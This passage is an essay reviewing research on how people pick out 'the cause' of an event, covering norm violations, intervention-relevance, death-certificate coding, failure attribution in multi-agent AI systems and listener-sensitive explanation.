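The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed which alternatives people considered without changing any norms. Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, told participants about a vending machine that dispenses pencils. Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each take a pencil, as both are allowed to. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test cannot get one. Some participants then described how the professor might not have taken a pencil. Others described how the professor's lever might not have delivered one, and a third group retold the story.

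On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 33 among those who had imagined the professor acting differently and 18 among those who had only retold the story. For the lever, the averages were 20 among those who had imagined it working differently and 9 among those who had only retold the story. So imagining an alternative raises causal ratings, but even the highest average was well on the side of disagreement.

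The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that the effect comes from the wording of the question. People can interpret "Did Mark cause the accident?" as being about what brought the accident about or about whether Mark is accountable for it, and they are more likely to choose the second interpretation when somebody has broken a rule. In their main experiment, which Phillips and Kominsky later repeated, a garden owner called Tom wants his two gardeners to use only one brand of fertiliser because he has read that mixing fertilisers can damage plants. Alex uses that brand, Benni uses another, and the plants they both look after dry up.

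Samland and Waldmann varied why Benni used the other brand. He decided to use it, picked it up by mistake, wasn't told which one to use because Tom forgot, or was lied to by Alex. Participants' answers about who caused the damage depended on these reasons. The broken instruction had no such influence when they were asked which *chemical* caused it. If people had been judging what physically damaged the plants, Benni's state of mind should have been irrelevant, and anything that made him seem more causal should have made his fertiliser seem more causal too. In another of their experiments, reported in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, participants learned the facts trial by trial, which put more emphasis on the causal mechanism, and the effect of norms disappeared.

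The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood think that "cause" has a single ordinary meaning, which is partly normative. Saying that Mark caused the accident is close to saying that he is responsible for it, so people who rate a rule-breaker as more of a cause are using the word correctly. Güver and Kneer explain that this account allows only considerations that properly bear on responsibility, such as what Mark knew or how skilled he was, and excludes his race, gender or general character.

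Sytsma's best evidence comes from repeating Alicke's experiment. Participants thought that the driver with the cocaine was also a worse driver. Driving ability does bear on responsibility for a crash, so that driver's higher causal rating need not show a bias. Sytsma also found that breaking a norm had little direct effect on causal ratings once he controlled for what the person knew and wanted.

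### Good outcomes

In the story about the receptionist's pens, the professor broke a rule and helped bring about a bad result. *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that either could explain why people called him the cause. A story with a good outcome separates the two explanations, because people don't blame anyone for a good outcome.

Alicke and colleagues describe a story that Hitchcock and Knobe gave to participants. An intern needs two signatures to give a patient a new drug. The pharmacist signs. The attending physician realises that the hospital has banned the drug because of its dangerous side effects, but signs too, and the patient recovers completely. Participants rated the physician as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist. Hitchcock and Knobe concluded that breaking the rule was enough to raise the rating, even when there was no harm to blame the physician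 for.

Alicke and colleagues reply that people can disapprove of signing for a banned drug whatever the outcome. They expect a good outcome to weaken the wish to blame but not necessarily remove it. They also object that the story had no version in which the patient died. On their model, a physician who broke the ban should seem more of a cause if the patient died than if the patient lived, while the outcome should make no such difference for a physician who obeyed it. Hitchcock and Knobe's account gives no reason to expect the outcome to matter in either case.

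The car battery story, which also ended well, gives some support to both sides. Billy's wrongdoing affected causal ratings, which fits Hitchcock and Knobe's account, but the effect was smaller than in the other stories, which fits Alicke's. A difference between one story and a few others could have many explanations, though. Finding the effect in stories with good outcomes counts against the simplest version of the blame account, in which people inflate causal ratings only to justify blame for harm, but not against the version Alicke defends.

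### Machines that malfunction

A machine cannot deserve blame, even when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so Phillips and Kominsky wrote two further versions of the vending machine story. In one, Professor Smith takes a pencil even though he knows professors are not allowed to. In the other, he wants an eraser and pulls the correct lever, which delivers the eraser but also malfunctions and drops a broken pencil. This malfunction happened all the time, so participants expected it. The lever was therefore not working as designed, but it was behaving as usual.

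When the professor broke the rule, the 258 participants in the analysis tended to choose him over the assistant as the cause, but had no similar preference for his lever over the assistant's. When the lever malfunctioned, they tended to choose it over the other lever, but had no similar preference for the professor. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) likewise reports that malfunctions affect causal judgements about objects much as immoral acts affect causal judgements about people.

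Malfunctions are a problem for Samland and Waldmann, because nobody who asks whether the lever caused the shortage is asking whether the lever is accountable for it. They could explain malfunctions separately, but Phillips and Kominsky argue that this would require three explanations for the similar effects of unlikely events, immoral acts and malfunctions, when a single explanation in terms of alternatives would do.

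Alicke and colleagues had already accepted that norm violations almost certainly decide what people cite as causes when no human agents are involved, so the blame account is consistent with the result. But it then implies that people pick faulty levers as causes for one reason and rule-breaking professors for another. This may well be true, since similar effects can have different sources. Sytsma and Livengood could point out that in ordinary English a faulty valve can be "responsible" for a leak. But Sytsma describes judgements of responsibility as "broadly moral evaluations", and it is hard to see what a moral evaluation of a lever would be.

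Phillips and Kominsky also reply to the fertiliser result. They suggest that people who hear about Benni's disobedience imagine Benni choosing differently, but don't imagine the chemical behaving differently. To check this, they repeated the garden experiment and first asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgements. But asking whether it is relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently is close to asking about fault, and Samland and Waldmann could say that participants heard it that way too.

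### People who did not know

*The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* (Kirfel and Phillips, 2022) reports two large experiments that repeated and extended twelve earlier studies of norm violations. Participants did not see people who unknowingly broke a norm as more causal than people who followed it.

This is a problem for a simple version of the alternatives account. Even if Alex lies to Benni about the fertiliser, Benni uses the wrong one, and the plants would have survived if he had used the right one. The other three accounts handle the case easily, because we don't usually blame people or hold them responsible for breaking a rule they couldn't have known about.

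Kirfel and Phillips defend the alternatives account by proposing that ignorance changes what seems abnormal. Given what Benni believed, he behaved normally, so people are less inclined to imagine him doing anything else. The repeat of the garden experiment fits this proposal, because Benni's reasons also affected whether participants thought alternatives to his action were relevant. But the defence makes the account harder to distinguish from its rivals, because the facts that make an action seem abnormal under this proposal are largely the same facts that make a person blameworthy.

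The research on ignorance also raises a difficulty for Samland and Waldmann. People see norm violators as more causal, but also as acting more freely and more intentionally, and even as less happy. An ambiguity in the word "cause" could explain only the judgments about causation.

What the people involved know seems to matter for unusual actions as well as forbidden ones. Kirfel and Lagnado found that the preference for the person who acted unusually depends partly on this knowledge (*Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, 2021). Their earlier paper *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* proposes that an action's rarity affects judgements about people by changing what those people know.

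Suppose that Anna runs a heater in the office every morning, Ben plugs in a second one for the first time, and the fuse blows. Ben could have expected Anna's heater to be on, but Anna had no reason to expect Ben's. If that is why people pick Ben as the cause, even a purely statistical norm works partly through something like responsibility. But people also pick the rarer event in cases about urns and stars, which have no expectations, so rarity must also have an effect of its own.

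### Silly rules

In the most recent test, Güver and Kneer used rules that have nothing to do with the harm. They ran five experiments with 2,688 participants after exclusions. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It catches fire on Mark's cigarette and injures several people.

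Some participants read a version that mentioned no rule, and others read one in which the festival had banned smoking. In a third version, the festival had banned going topless and Mark came in his underwear. In a fourth, it had asked everyone to wear a green cap for a world record attempt, and Mark decided not to. A second story had the same design. Mark left rubbish bags outside his building, sparks from nearby construction work set them alight, and the fire injured several tenants. In the versions with a rule, he had broken a ban on leaving things near entrances, a rule that rubbish bags must be blue, or a rule that tenants must tie them with a sailor's knot.

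The table shows how much each broken rule raised the rating of Mark as a cause, compared with the version without a rule. The units are standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. In the "separate groups" column, each person read only one version. In the other column, each person read the version without a rule next to one of the others and rated both.

| Rule that Mark broke | Separate groups | Side by side |
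|---|---|---|
| Festival: no smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival: no going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Festival: green caps | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Rubbish: nothing near entrances | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Rubbish: blue bags only | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Rubbish: sailor's knots | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Participants who read only one version rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries when he had refused to wear a cap. When participants saw the versions side by side, the effect of the cap and the knot was too small to be statistically significant, and more than three-quarters gave Mark the same causal rating with and without the silly rule. Most people apparently don't think such rules should count, but are influenced by them when they see only one version.

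This is what Alicke would expect, and it is a serious problem for Sytsma and Livengood, because wearing the wrong hat does not make anyone responsible for a fire. Their usual reply is that participants draw a reasonable inference from the broken rule, for instance that Mark is careless. To test that reply, Güver and Kneer asked some participants, before telling them about the fire, whether Mark could have foreseen injuries. Breaking the rules about knots and bag colours made no difference to their answers, but it still raised their later ratings of Mark as a cause. Sytsma and Livengood could also accept that anything that affects judgements of responsibility may affect judgements of causation. But then a judgement swayed by prejudice would count as a correct use of the word "cause", which they don't want to say.

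Silly rules are also a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe, because the powder would have caught fire even if Mark had worn a cap. Güver and Kneer call this evidence preliminary, since they did not ask participants whether they thought the cap would have made a difference. A defender of the alternatives account could also suggest that breaking any rule draws attention to Mark and leads people to imagine him behaving better in every way, including not smoking. Nobody has tested this suggestion on these stories, and adopting it would make the account much less precise.

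Güver and Kneer also found that the effect of a broken rule on causal ratings was no longer significant once they controlled for ratings of blame. This fits the idea that people judge blame first and that this influences their judgement of cause. But the same people gave both ratings after reading the whole story, so the analysis can't show which judgement produced the other.

Alicke's blame account has difficulty explaining the results for rules that did bear on the harm. About two-thirds of the participants who compared the two smokers side by side still gave them different causal ratings, and the effect of the smoking ban remained fairly large. If the effect were only a bias, the comparison should have removed more of it. Güver and Kneer suggest that defenders of the blame account could call this a stubborn bias, like the tendency to choose differently depending on whether a question is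 worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. That is possible, but one could defend almost any claim of bias in the same way. Samland and Waldmann would also have to explain why people gave a single question two meanings when they answered it for both smokers on the same page.

The experiments used only three stories, and all participants lived in the United States. Still, they suggest that people inflate the causal role of someone they disapprove of, and that most stop doing so when they can see that the misconduct was irrelevant. They also suggest that people give extra weight to misconduct that the harm depended on, and that most continue to do so on reflection. Güver and Kneer leave open whether giving this extra weight is a mistake.

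### Who caused the quarrel?

Suppose a user describes a quarrel between two flatmates and asks an assistant who caused it. Eli read Dana's diary, and Dana, who had come home in a foul mood, threw his phone. The quarrel would not have happened if Eli had left the diary alone, or if Dana had been in a better mood. Eli also never does the washing-up, but that did not contribute to the quarrel.

If Alicke is right, the assistant should avoid singling out Eli as the cause. It could say that the quarrel required both the reading of the diary and the bad mood, and add as a separate point that reading someone's diary is wrong. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, it can name the reading of the diary as the cause, since leaving the diary alone is the alternative the flatmates should consider.

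On Samland and Waldmann's account, the assistant has to work out which question the user is asking. The user may want to know how the quarrel started, which calls for the sequence of events, or who should apologise, which calls for a judgement about fault. If Sytsma and Livengood are right, "Eli caused it" is already an accusation, so before saying it the assistant should find out whether Eli knew the notebook was a diary. "You both caused it" would not be neutral either, because it would accuse Dana too.

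None of the four accounts gives the assistant a good reason to count the washing-up against Eli. But a user who is angry with him may well mention it, and the experiments with silly rules suggest that it could make him seem more of a cause. The assistant can use the side-by-side comparison to check its answer by asking whether it would say the same if Eli washed up every night. If it wouldn't, the answer is wrong.

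The same check works for the collision on the footpath. If Mark had broken only a rule about wearing a helmet, the assistant should answer as if he had broken no rule, because his wearing one would not have protected Lauren. If he had broken the ban on rollerblading there, the assistant could say that a cat startled Lauren into stepping sideways, and that Mark, who should not have been skating on the footpath, could not stop in time. That answer is accurate on all four accounts because it doesn't depend on what "cause" means.

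## Should the cause named be the condition someone can change?

A park can enforce a ban on rollerblading, but nobody can stop cats from jumping out at pedestrians. That is a reason to name Mark as the cause of the collision even if we don't want to blame him. Many philosophers think people care about causes mainly because knowing them helps people change things, and some institutions choose causes by rules with the same aim. An assistant can often use this norm, intervention-relevance, to choose between true answers. But several conditions may be equally easy to change, and sometimes the easiest one is the wrong one to name.

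### Causes as handles

R. G. Collingwood gave an extreme version of the idea in 1938. As quoted in *Causalita e manipolazione* (2013), Collingwood held that for each person, the cause of an event is the condition that person can produce or prevent. For the cook, the cause of the kitchen damage is then the decision to leave the pan, while for a landlord who looks after the alarms, it is the dead alarm. The two do not disagree, because each names the condition within their own control. Collingwood accepted that for a mere spectator there are no causes. This is hard to believe, because it means a neighbour watching the smoke from across the street could not truly say that anything caused the fire.

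In *Causation and Recipes* (1955), Douglas Gasking linked causes to techniques instead of to particular people. On his account, roughly, A causes B if people have a way of producing A that is also, in the right circumstances, a way of producing B. Price and Peter Menzies later defended an "agency theory" in the same tradition. They argued that the ordinary notions of cause and effect are essentially connected with our ability to intervene in the world.

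Stars affect one another although nobody can move a star, which is an obvious difficulty for such theories. James Woodward's interventionism still connects causation with manipulation but does not require that anyone be able to carry it out. In the rough formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, if C is a cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. Our interest in control explains why we want to know about causes, but it is not part of the definition.

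Interventionism alone does not solve the selection problem, since all four conditions in the kitchen count as causes. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe try to fill this gap by arguing that people can learn from a situation's causal structure which factors they *could* manipulate, and from the causes they single out which ones they *should*. They claim only that people's ordinary criteria tend to pick out good targets for intervention, which makes the criteria worth having. They do not mean this as a definition or as a description of what people consciously ask themselves.

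The main example is the story about the receptionist's pens. Stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking a pen would have prevented the shortage. Stopping the professor, who broke the rule by taking one, seems more suitable, and people also name the professor as the cause.

This argument depends heavily on the word "suitable." The professors had already ignored repeated reminders from the receptionist, so asking the assistants to hold back might have been more effective. Correcting the professor seems better mainly because the professor was in the wrong. The example therefore shows that people prefer interventions that restore a norm, which may not be the ones most likely to succeed.

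### Feasible, reliable and within the listener's power

To say that someone can change a condition may mean that changing it is feasible, that changing it reliably changes the outcome, or that the person asking has the power to change it. A condition can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Removing the oxygen from the kitchen would prevent every fire there, but it isn't feasible. Staying with the pan is feasible and would have prevented this fire, but it is less reliable as a policy, because people who resolve to watch the stove still leave it to answer the phone. A working alarm is also feasible, and it limits the damage from toaster and candle fires as well as pan fires, if somebody is close enough to hear it.

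Suppose a stove with an automatic cut-off would have switched itself off before the oil caught fire. The manufacturer could feasibly fit cut-offs, and they are more reliable than anyone's memory. The missing cut-off may be the most useful cause to name for the manufacturer's engineers, but a tenant who cannot replace the stove would get more from hearing about the alarm.

Whether listeners can change a condition is also a separate question from whether they already know about it. The tenant who disconnected the alarm may still be the person who most needs to hear that doing so made the difference.

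### Do causal judgements track effective interventions?

*Looking back to plan ahead* proposes that people's causal judgements approximate a calculation of which actions are effective. When people judge that a product sold because of its advertising campaign and not a celebrity's endorsement, they learn something about how to sell the next product. Over many cases, such judgements would teach people how to bring about outcomes.

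The most detailed data come from an earlier experiment by Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019). *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes a casino game in which Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if the first is green and the second is blue. Joe draws both and wins. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win. The proportions of green and blue balls each took ten values, from 10% to 100%, which made 100 versions of the game. The 999 participants gave 4,964 ratings.

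As in earlier studies, the green ball got higher ratings when green was rare and when blue was common. In a second experiment, where either ball was enough to win, both effects reversed.

Participants rated causes but didn't choose actions, so the experiments test the link with interventions only indirectly. But we can calculate how effective each intervention would have been and compare that with the ratings. Suppose Joe needs both a green ball and a blue ball to win, and his chances of drawing them are 10% and 90%. His chance of winning is 9%. Guaranteeing the green ball would raise it to 90%, while guaranteeing the blue one would raise it only to 10%. The rare ball is therefore the better one to secure, and people also rate it as more of a cause.

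More generally, let C and A be two independent conditions. The table shows how much someone would raise the probability of the outcome by making sure C happens, and how much they would lower it by preventing C.

| Structure | Gain from making C happen | Reduction from preventing C |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | P(A) × (1 − P(C)) | P(A) × P(C) |
| Disjunctive | (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(C)) | (1 − P(A)) × P(C) |

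In the conjunctive game, the ratings fall as C becomes more common and rise as A does, as do the values in the "making C happen" column. In the disjunctive game, the ratings move in the same direction as the values in the "preventing C" column. So people's judgements resemble a different measure of effectiveness in each structure. They match these measures only in direction, though. Morris and colleagues found nonlinear effects in the ratings that existing theories did not capture well.

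The calculation is less helpful for accidents, where people usually want to know how to prevent the outcome. When an outcome requires both A and C, the benefit of preventing either one is the same, P(A) × P(C). Removing any one necessary condition prevents the outcome, so effectiveness alone cannot explain why people pick the professor over the assistant as the cause, or the dead alarm over the oxygen.

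A defender of the account could reply that an abnormal condition is usually easier to change, because if something usually happens differently, it can happen differently. Most kitchens, for example, have a working alarm. This seems right in many cases, but it appeals to feasibility, which Joe's game did not test.

### The underlying cause of death

Every country that compiles statistics on causes of death faces the selection problem on a large scale, since people often die with several diseases that each contributed. The World Health Organization's rule is to count one "underlying cause" for each death. The WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. The guide justifies the rule on the grounds that public health measures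 prevent deaths by breaking this chain.

Doctors record the chain in Part 1 of the death certificate, with the final condition on the top line and earlier ones below it. Part 2 is for other conditions that contributed. One of the guide's examples reads:

- Part 1, line (a): sepsis
- Part 1, line (b): arterial disease, arterial embolism of left leg
- Part 2: colon cancer

The person coding the certificate works through it as follows:

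1. Find the first condition on the lowest line in use that could have caused everything above it. This is arterial disease.
2. Look for a more specific description of the same condition. The embolism, a blockage in an artery of the leg, is a specific kind of arterial disease and replaces it.
3. Because the answer has changed, check again whether another condition on the certificate obviously caused it. Colon cancer is an obvious cause of an arterial embolism, so colon cancer becomes the underlying cause.

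The rule selects a disease that the doctor had not placed in the chain, rather than the infection that killed the patient. This makes sense for a health agency that wants to reduce deaths, but surgeons reviewing the same death might learn more from asking why the patient developed sepsis.

The guide then adds atherosclerosis, a disease of the artery walls, on line (c) of the same certificate, where it counts as the start of the chain. Under a special instruction, the coder replaces it with arterial disease, then again replaces that with the embolism, the more specific term. This time the coder does not look for a further cause, because the certificate already gives a correct one, atherosclerosis. The official underlying cause therefore changes from colon cancer to the embolism, which isn't the start of the chain either.

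Such results come from having rules that thousands of coders can apply in the same way. The WHO says the rules are meant to produce standardised data, and no step in the example requires coders to consider whether anybody could have prevented the cancer. The rules are based on the assumption that an earlier link is usually a better place to intervene. In another of the guide's examples, tooth decay leads to an abscess under the jaw and then to fatal sepsis, and the underlying cause is the tooth decay, which a dentist could have treated. The assumption is weaker for diseases that nobody knows how to prevent.

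### The decisive error in a failed run

Developers of AI agents have made changeability part of the definition of a cause. In an agent team, several language models divide up a task, with one browsing the web, for example, and another checking the result. When the team gives a wrong answer, its developers need to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. They assume that the steps before the mistake stay the same and the later ones adjust to the correction.

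Suppose a team of agents has to find a train fare. At step 4 the browsing agent copies last year's price, and at step 9 the checking agent approves it. Correcting either step would have produced the right fare, so both errors are decisive. When there is more than one decisive error, Zhang and colleagues name the earliest, which here is the browsing agent's. Naming the checking agent's error may be more useful, since a better checker would also catch other agents' mistakes. In the kitchen example, the same rule would pick the disconnection of the alarm, which happened a month before the cook left the pan.

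Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent more than 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these by discussion. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to judge which mistakes were the most severe, and Zhang and colleagues admit this can be subjective.

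They then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over two kinds of agent system, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
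| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once helped the model identify the agent, but it did worse than chance at identifying the step. Reasoning models did not solve the problem in 2025 either. On the long logs of a mature, hand-built team of agents, OpenAI's o1 identified the step with 13.8% accuracy when it read step by step, and DeepSeek R1 reached 6.9%.

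Accuracy on the exact step has improved since then but remains low in recent work. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that a method called EMFA had the best step accuracy among those it compared, but that all the methods were much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. In one of its tests, "direct LLM screening", the model found the right step in 19% of the logs from the hand-built team and the right agent in 53%. For logs from automatically generated teams, the figures were 29% and 42%.

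Some of these errors may reflect the choice of label. A model that names the checker at step 9 gets no credit if the experts chose the browser at step 4, even though correcting either step would have been enough. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, that removes part of this uncertainty. Its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures. Each inserted error is therefore known to have been necessary for the failure, whereas the experts behind Who&When had to judge this from the logs. But an inserted error is also the most obviously abnormal event in the run, so a model that finds it may be picking out whatever is unusual rather than what would have been worth changing.

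### When several changes would have worked

As the train fare example shows, changeability often fails to pick out a single cause, because two necessary conditions may be equally easy and reliable to correct. The assistant then needs a further rule, such as "choose the earliest", and a reason for using it. Consistency can be that reason in statistics and benchmarks, but a user asking about a single event has less reason to care about it.

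Another response is to accept more than one answer. According to *DeFA* (2026), some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models identify the steps that led to a failure and, for each, give a reason and the action the agent should have taken. For a developer, "the browser should have checked the date, and the checker should have opened the page" is more useful than either half alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), however, still defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

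People may also select combinations when they talk about causes in everyday life. *Plural Causes* gives the example of someone who eats cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie, and who gets a stomachache after eating two or more desserts. The natural answer is that the cake and the pie together caused it, which is still a selection because it omits the cheese.

### The victim's conduct

Lauren could have avoided the collision with the skater by glancing over her shoulder before she stepped aside. That may have been the easiest change anyone could have made, but saying she caused the accident by not looking seems unfair, since skating was banned on the footpath.

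The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a proposal in 1970 that could lead to this answer. As *Cause and Norm* describes it, the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the least cost. Holding that person responsible gives the right people an incentive to take precautions, which keeps the total cost to society low. If a glance takes less effort than skating somewhere else, then Lauren is the cause under this proposal.

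Hitchcock and Knobe note the similarity to their own view but say that their criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. They could reply that Mark is the better target because he broke a rule, while Lauren behaved normally. This reply avoids naming Lauren as the cause, but only by giving normality priority over ease of change. It would protect her less if she had been breaking a rule herself, for instance by walking in a cycle lane.

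Another reason not to name her is that the easiest way to prevent one accident can be a poor way to prevent accidents in general. A glance would have prevented this collision, but relying on glances requires every pedestrian to be alert all the time, whereas enforcing the ban would protect even the distracted ones.

Lauren may still want to know what she could do differently. An assistant can tell her that Mark hit her while skating where he was not allowed to, and add that looking behind her might help her avoid another skater. The assistant can give this advice about what is within her power without calling her the cause.

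### Do complex failures have a root cause?

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, rejects the search for a single cause. He argues that hospitals, power plants and transport systems have so many defences that a catastrophe requires several small faults to combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. He therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to name one fault as the "root cause", and says people do so out of a social need to blame something specific.

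So far this repeats Mill's argument, which goes too far because it would also count against telling the kitchen's owner about the alarm.

Cook has a better argument about remedies. The hidden faults in a complex system change constantly, so the same combination is very unlikely to occur again. Blocking the last action before an accident therefore prevents little, and the new safeguard complicates the system, creating more ways for it to fail. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because investigators who know the outcome think the people involved should have seen it coming. The treatise presents an expert's reasoning in eighteen short claims, but it has no accident data to show how often such remedies fail.

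We can accept this argument without giving up causal selection, because it is about reliability. It counts against naming a condition that mattered only once, such as one operator's slip, but much less against naming one that contributes to many different accidents. The rule for death certificates can work with a single cause partly because similar chains of disease recur in thousands of patients. Failed agent runs also have recurring causes. GPT-4o was poor at explaining individual failures in the hand-built team, but with all three ways of reading the logs, it agreed with the experts that the web-browsing agent made decisive errors most often. A developer could start improving that agent without knowing exactly what went wrong in each run.

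Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for the root cause of a website outage. Somebody mistyped a setting, the automatic test that would have caught the mistake was switched off, and the backup servers used the same faulty file. The next outage will probably start with a different mistake, so "a typing error" is the least useful of the three answers. The assistant could say that the typing error took down the site because the test was off and the backups shared the file. If the incident form has room for only one cause, the disabled test is a reasonable choice, since it is easy to switch back on and would catch other mistakes too.

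## Should the answer depend on what the listener knows and wants to know?

The engineer who asks about the website outage may have switched off the automatic test herself and already realised that it would have caught the mistake. Naming the disabled test would then tell her nothing new, but she may not know that the backup servers shared the faulty file. Her manager may know neither fact and need to hear both. A listener's knowledge affects which causes are worth mentioning, but not which conditions were causes, because the outage depended on the same conditions whoever asks about it.

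### Why this and not that?

The unstated contrasts that Hesslow found in why-questions were already central to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1980 theory of explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses one of van Fraassen's examples, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker who stresses "Adam" is asking why he ate it and nobody else did, while one who stresses "apple" is asking why he ate that and not some other food. Typed questions seldom show stress, so an assistant often has to guess which contrast the user means.

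In his later essay on causal explanation, Lewis treated a contrast as a way of asking for one part of an event's causal history. His example was the question of why he visited Melbourne in 1979, and not Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. Monash University's invitation answers the question because it was part of the history of the actual visit and would not have been part of the history of a visit to the other places. Having some free time would have been part of any of those histories, so it does not answer the question.

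The correct explanation of an event can depend on what the listener is asking. Hilton analyses the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger soon after launch in 1986. Rubber rings sealed its booster rockets, the cold that morning made the rubber stiff, and a seal burned through. If someone asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, the answer is the cold weather, because the earlier launches had relied on the same kind of seal. If someone asks what was wrong with the design, the answer is the seals. Hilton points out that the seals are a necessary condition even when they aren't worth mentioning in answer to the first question, so engineers should still redesign them.

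When nobody states a contrast, people seem to supply one. Hilton sorts several psychological theories by the contrast they assume. Some concern the question "why this and not what normally happens?", which is answered by a condition that departs from a statistical norm. Others concern "why did he do this and not what he should have done?", which is answered by a departure from a prescriptive norm. Naming the abnormal condition is therefore one way to serve listeners, assuming they have the normal case in mind. That assumption is wrong when someone asks about a regularity, as scientists often do when they ask why things normally happen the way they do.

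The wording of a question can show which contrast the asker has in mind. In a study by Ann McGill that Hilton describes, people tended to explain their own choice of chemistry as a subject by something about chemistry, and a roommate's choice by something about the roommate. The difference shrank greatly when the question was "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", because "in particular" makes the comparison with other people explicit.

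### What the listener already assumes

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed four rules that people follow in cooperative conversation: say what is true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Hilton applies them to explanations. "Because it was launched in cold weather" is a true explanation of the Challenger disaster, but a listener who has never heard of the seals cannot see why the weather mattered. An engineer who knows about the cold learns more from hearing about the seals. Calling them "O-rings" helps only people who know the term.

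The rules can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" is more likely to be true than "a seal burned through in the right-hand booster", because it rules out less, but it is of little use to an engineer. An assistant can then give the precise answer and say how sure it is.

What a listener assumes also depends on general knowledge. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people single out the condition that is abnormal in light of what they know. The idea came from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose a train crashed, and its speed, its load and a bent rail were all necessary for the crash. Trains regularly carry that load at that speed without crashing, so people call the bent rail the cause and treat the load and speed as background.

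Hilton and Slugoski gave people the same pattern of facts about different events. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda, Ralph trips over almost every other partner, and he has almost always tripped over Linda before. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else does too, and Sally almost always buys something, both at this supermarket and at almost every other. Participants attributed the stumble to something special about Ralph and something special about Linda. For the purchase, they said there was nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

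Nobody had told participants what other people do with other dance partners or at other supermarkets, and Hilton argues that they filled this gap from their own experience. They knew that dancers trip only sometimes, so Ralph and Linda stood out as clumsy. They also knew that most shoppers buy something, so Sally didn't stand out. People with different experience should therefore choose different causes from the same facts.

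New background knowledge can make a cause less worth mentioning without making it any less a cause. In an example that Hilton tested, a hammer strikes a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that the factory routinely tests watches by hitting them with a hammer, they rated the blow as a less informative and less relevant explanation, but they still believed that the watch broke because of it. A fault in the glass was now the better explanation. In another example, a man blames the factory where he works for his lung cancer. After learning that he smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family, participants found this explanation less informative and relevant too, but they also became less sure that the factory had caused his cancer.

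When an assistant changes which cause it names, it should make clear whether it did so because the listener already knows about the first cause or because the evidence has changed. For example, an assistant might stop mentioning Challenger's seals to an engineer who already knows about them, but the seals would still need fixing. They may not need fixing if the assistant stopped mentioning them because the evidence now points to the fuel tank.

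People adjust their explanations to their listeners. *Attribution in Conversational Context* (1993) found in experiments that speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew about it. People also seem keen to pass on what they have worked out. In an experiment with 284 participants, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that people disproportionately named causes they had inferred rather than seen. That may help a listener who can't see those causes either, but an assistant that names an inferred cause should say that it inferred it.

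Tim Miller's 2019 survey of explanation in the social sciences brought much of this older research to people who build AI systems. Miller argued that explanations are contrastive, that people select a few causes from many, and that explaining is a social exchange that depends on what each side believes. Researchers have since turned such observations into models that calculate which cause a particular listener needs.

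### What the listener will do with the answer

In the model that Harding and colleagues built, a speaker chooses among true causal statements. The best one leads the listener to the best decision, after subtracting a cost for length and difficulty. They illustrate it with a thatched house that burns down during a drought. The fire required both the thatch and the drought. Bob lives nearby under a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. He knows that the house had thatch and that there was a drought, but not whether either can cause fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely:

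- Thatch alone causes fires.
- Drought alone causes fires.
- A fire requires both.
- Either is enough.

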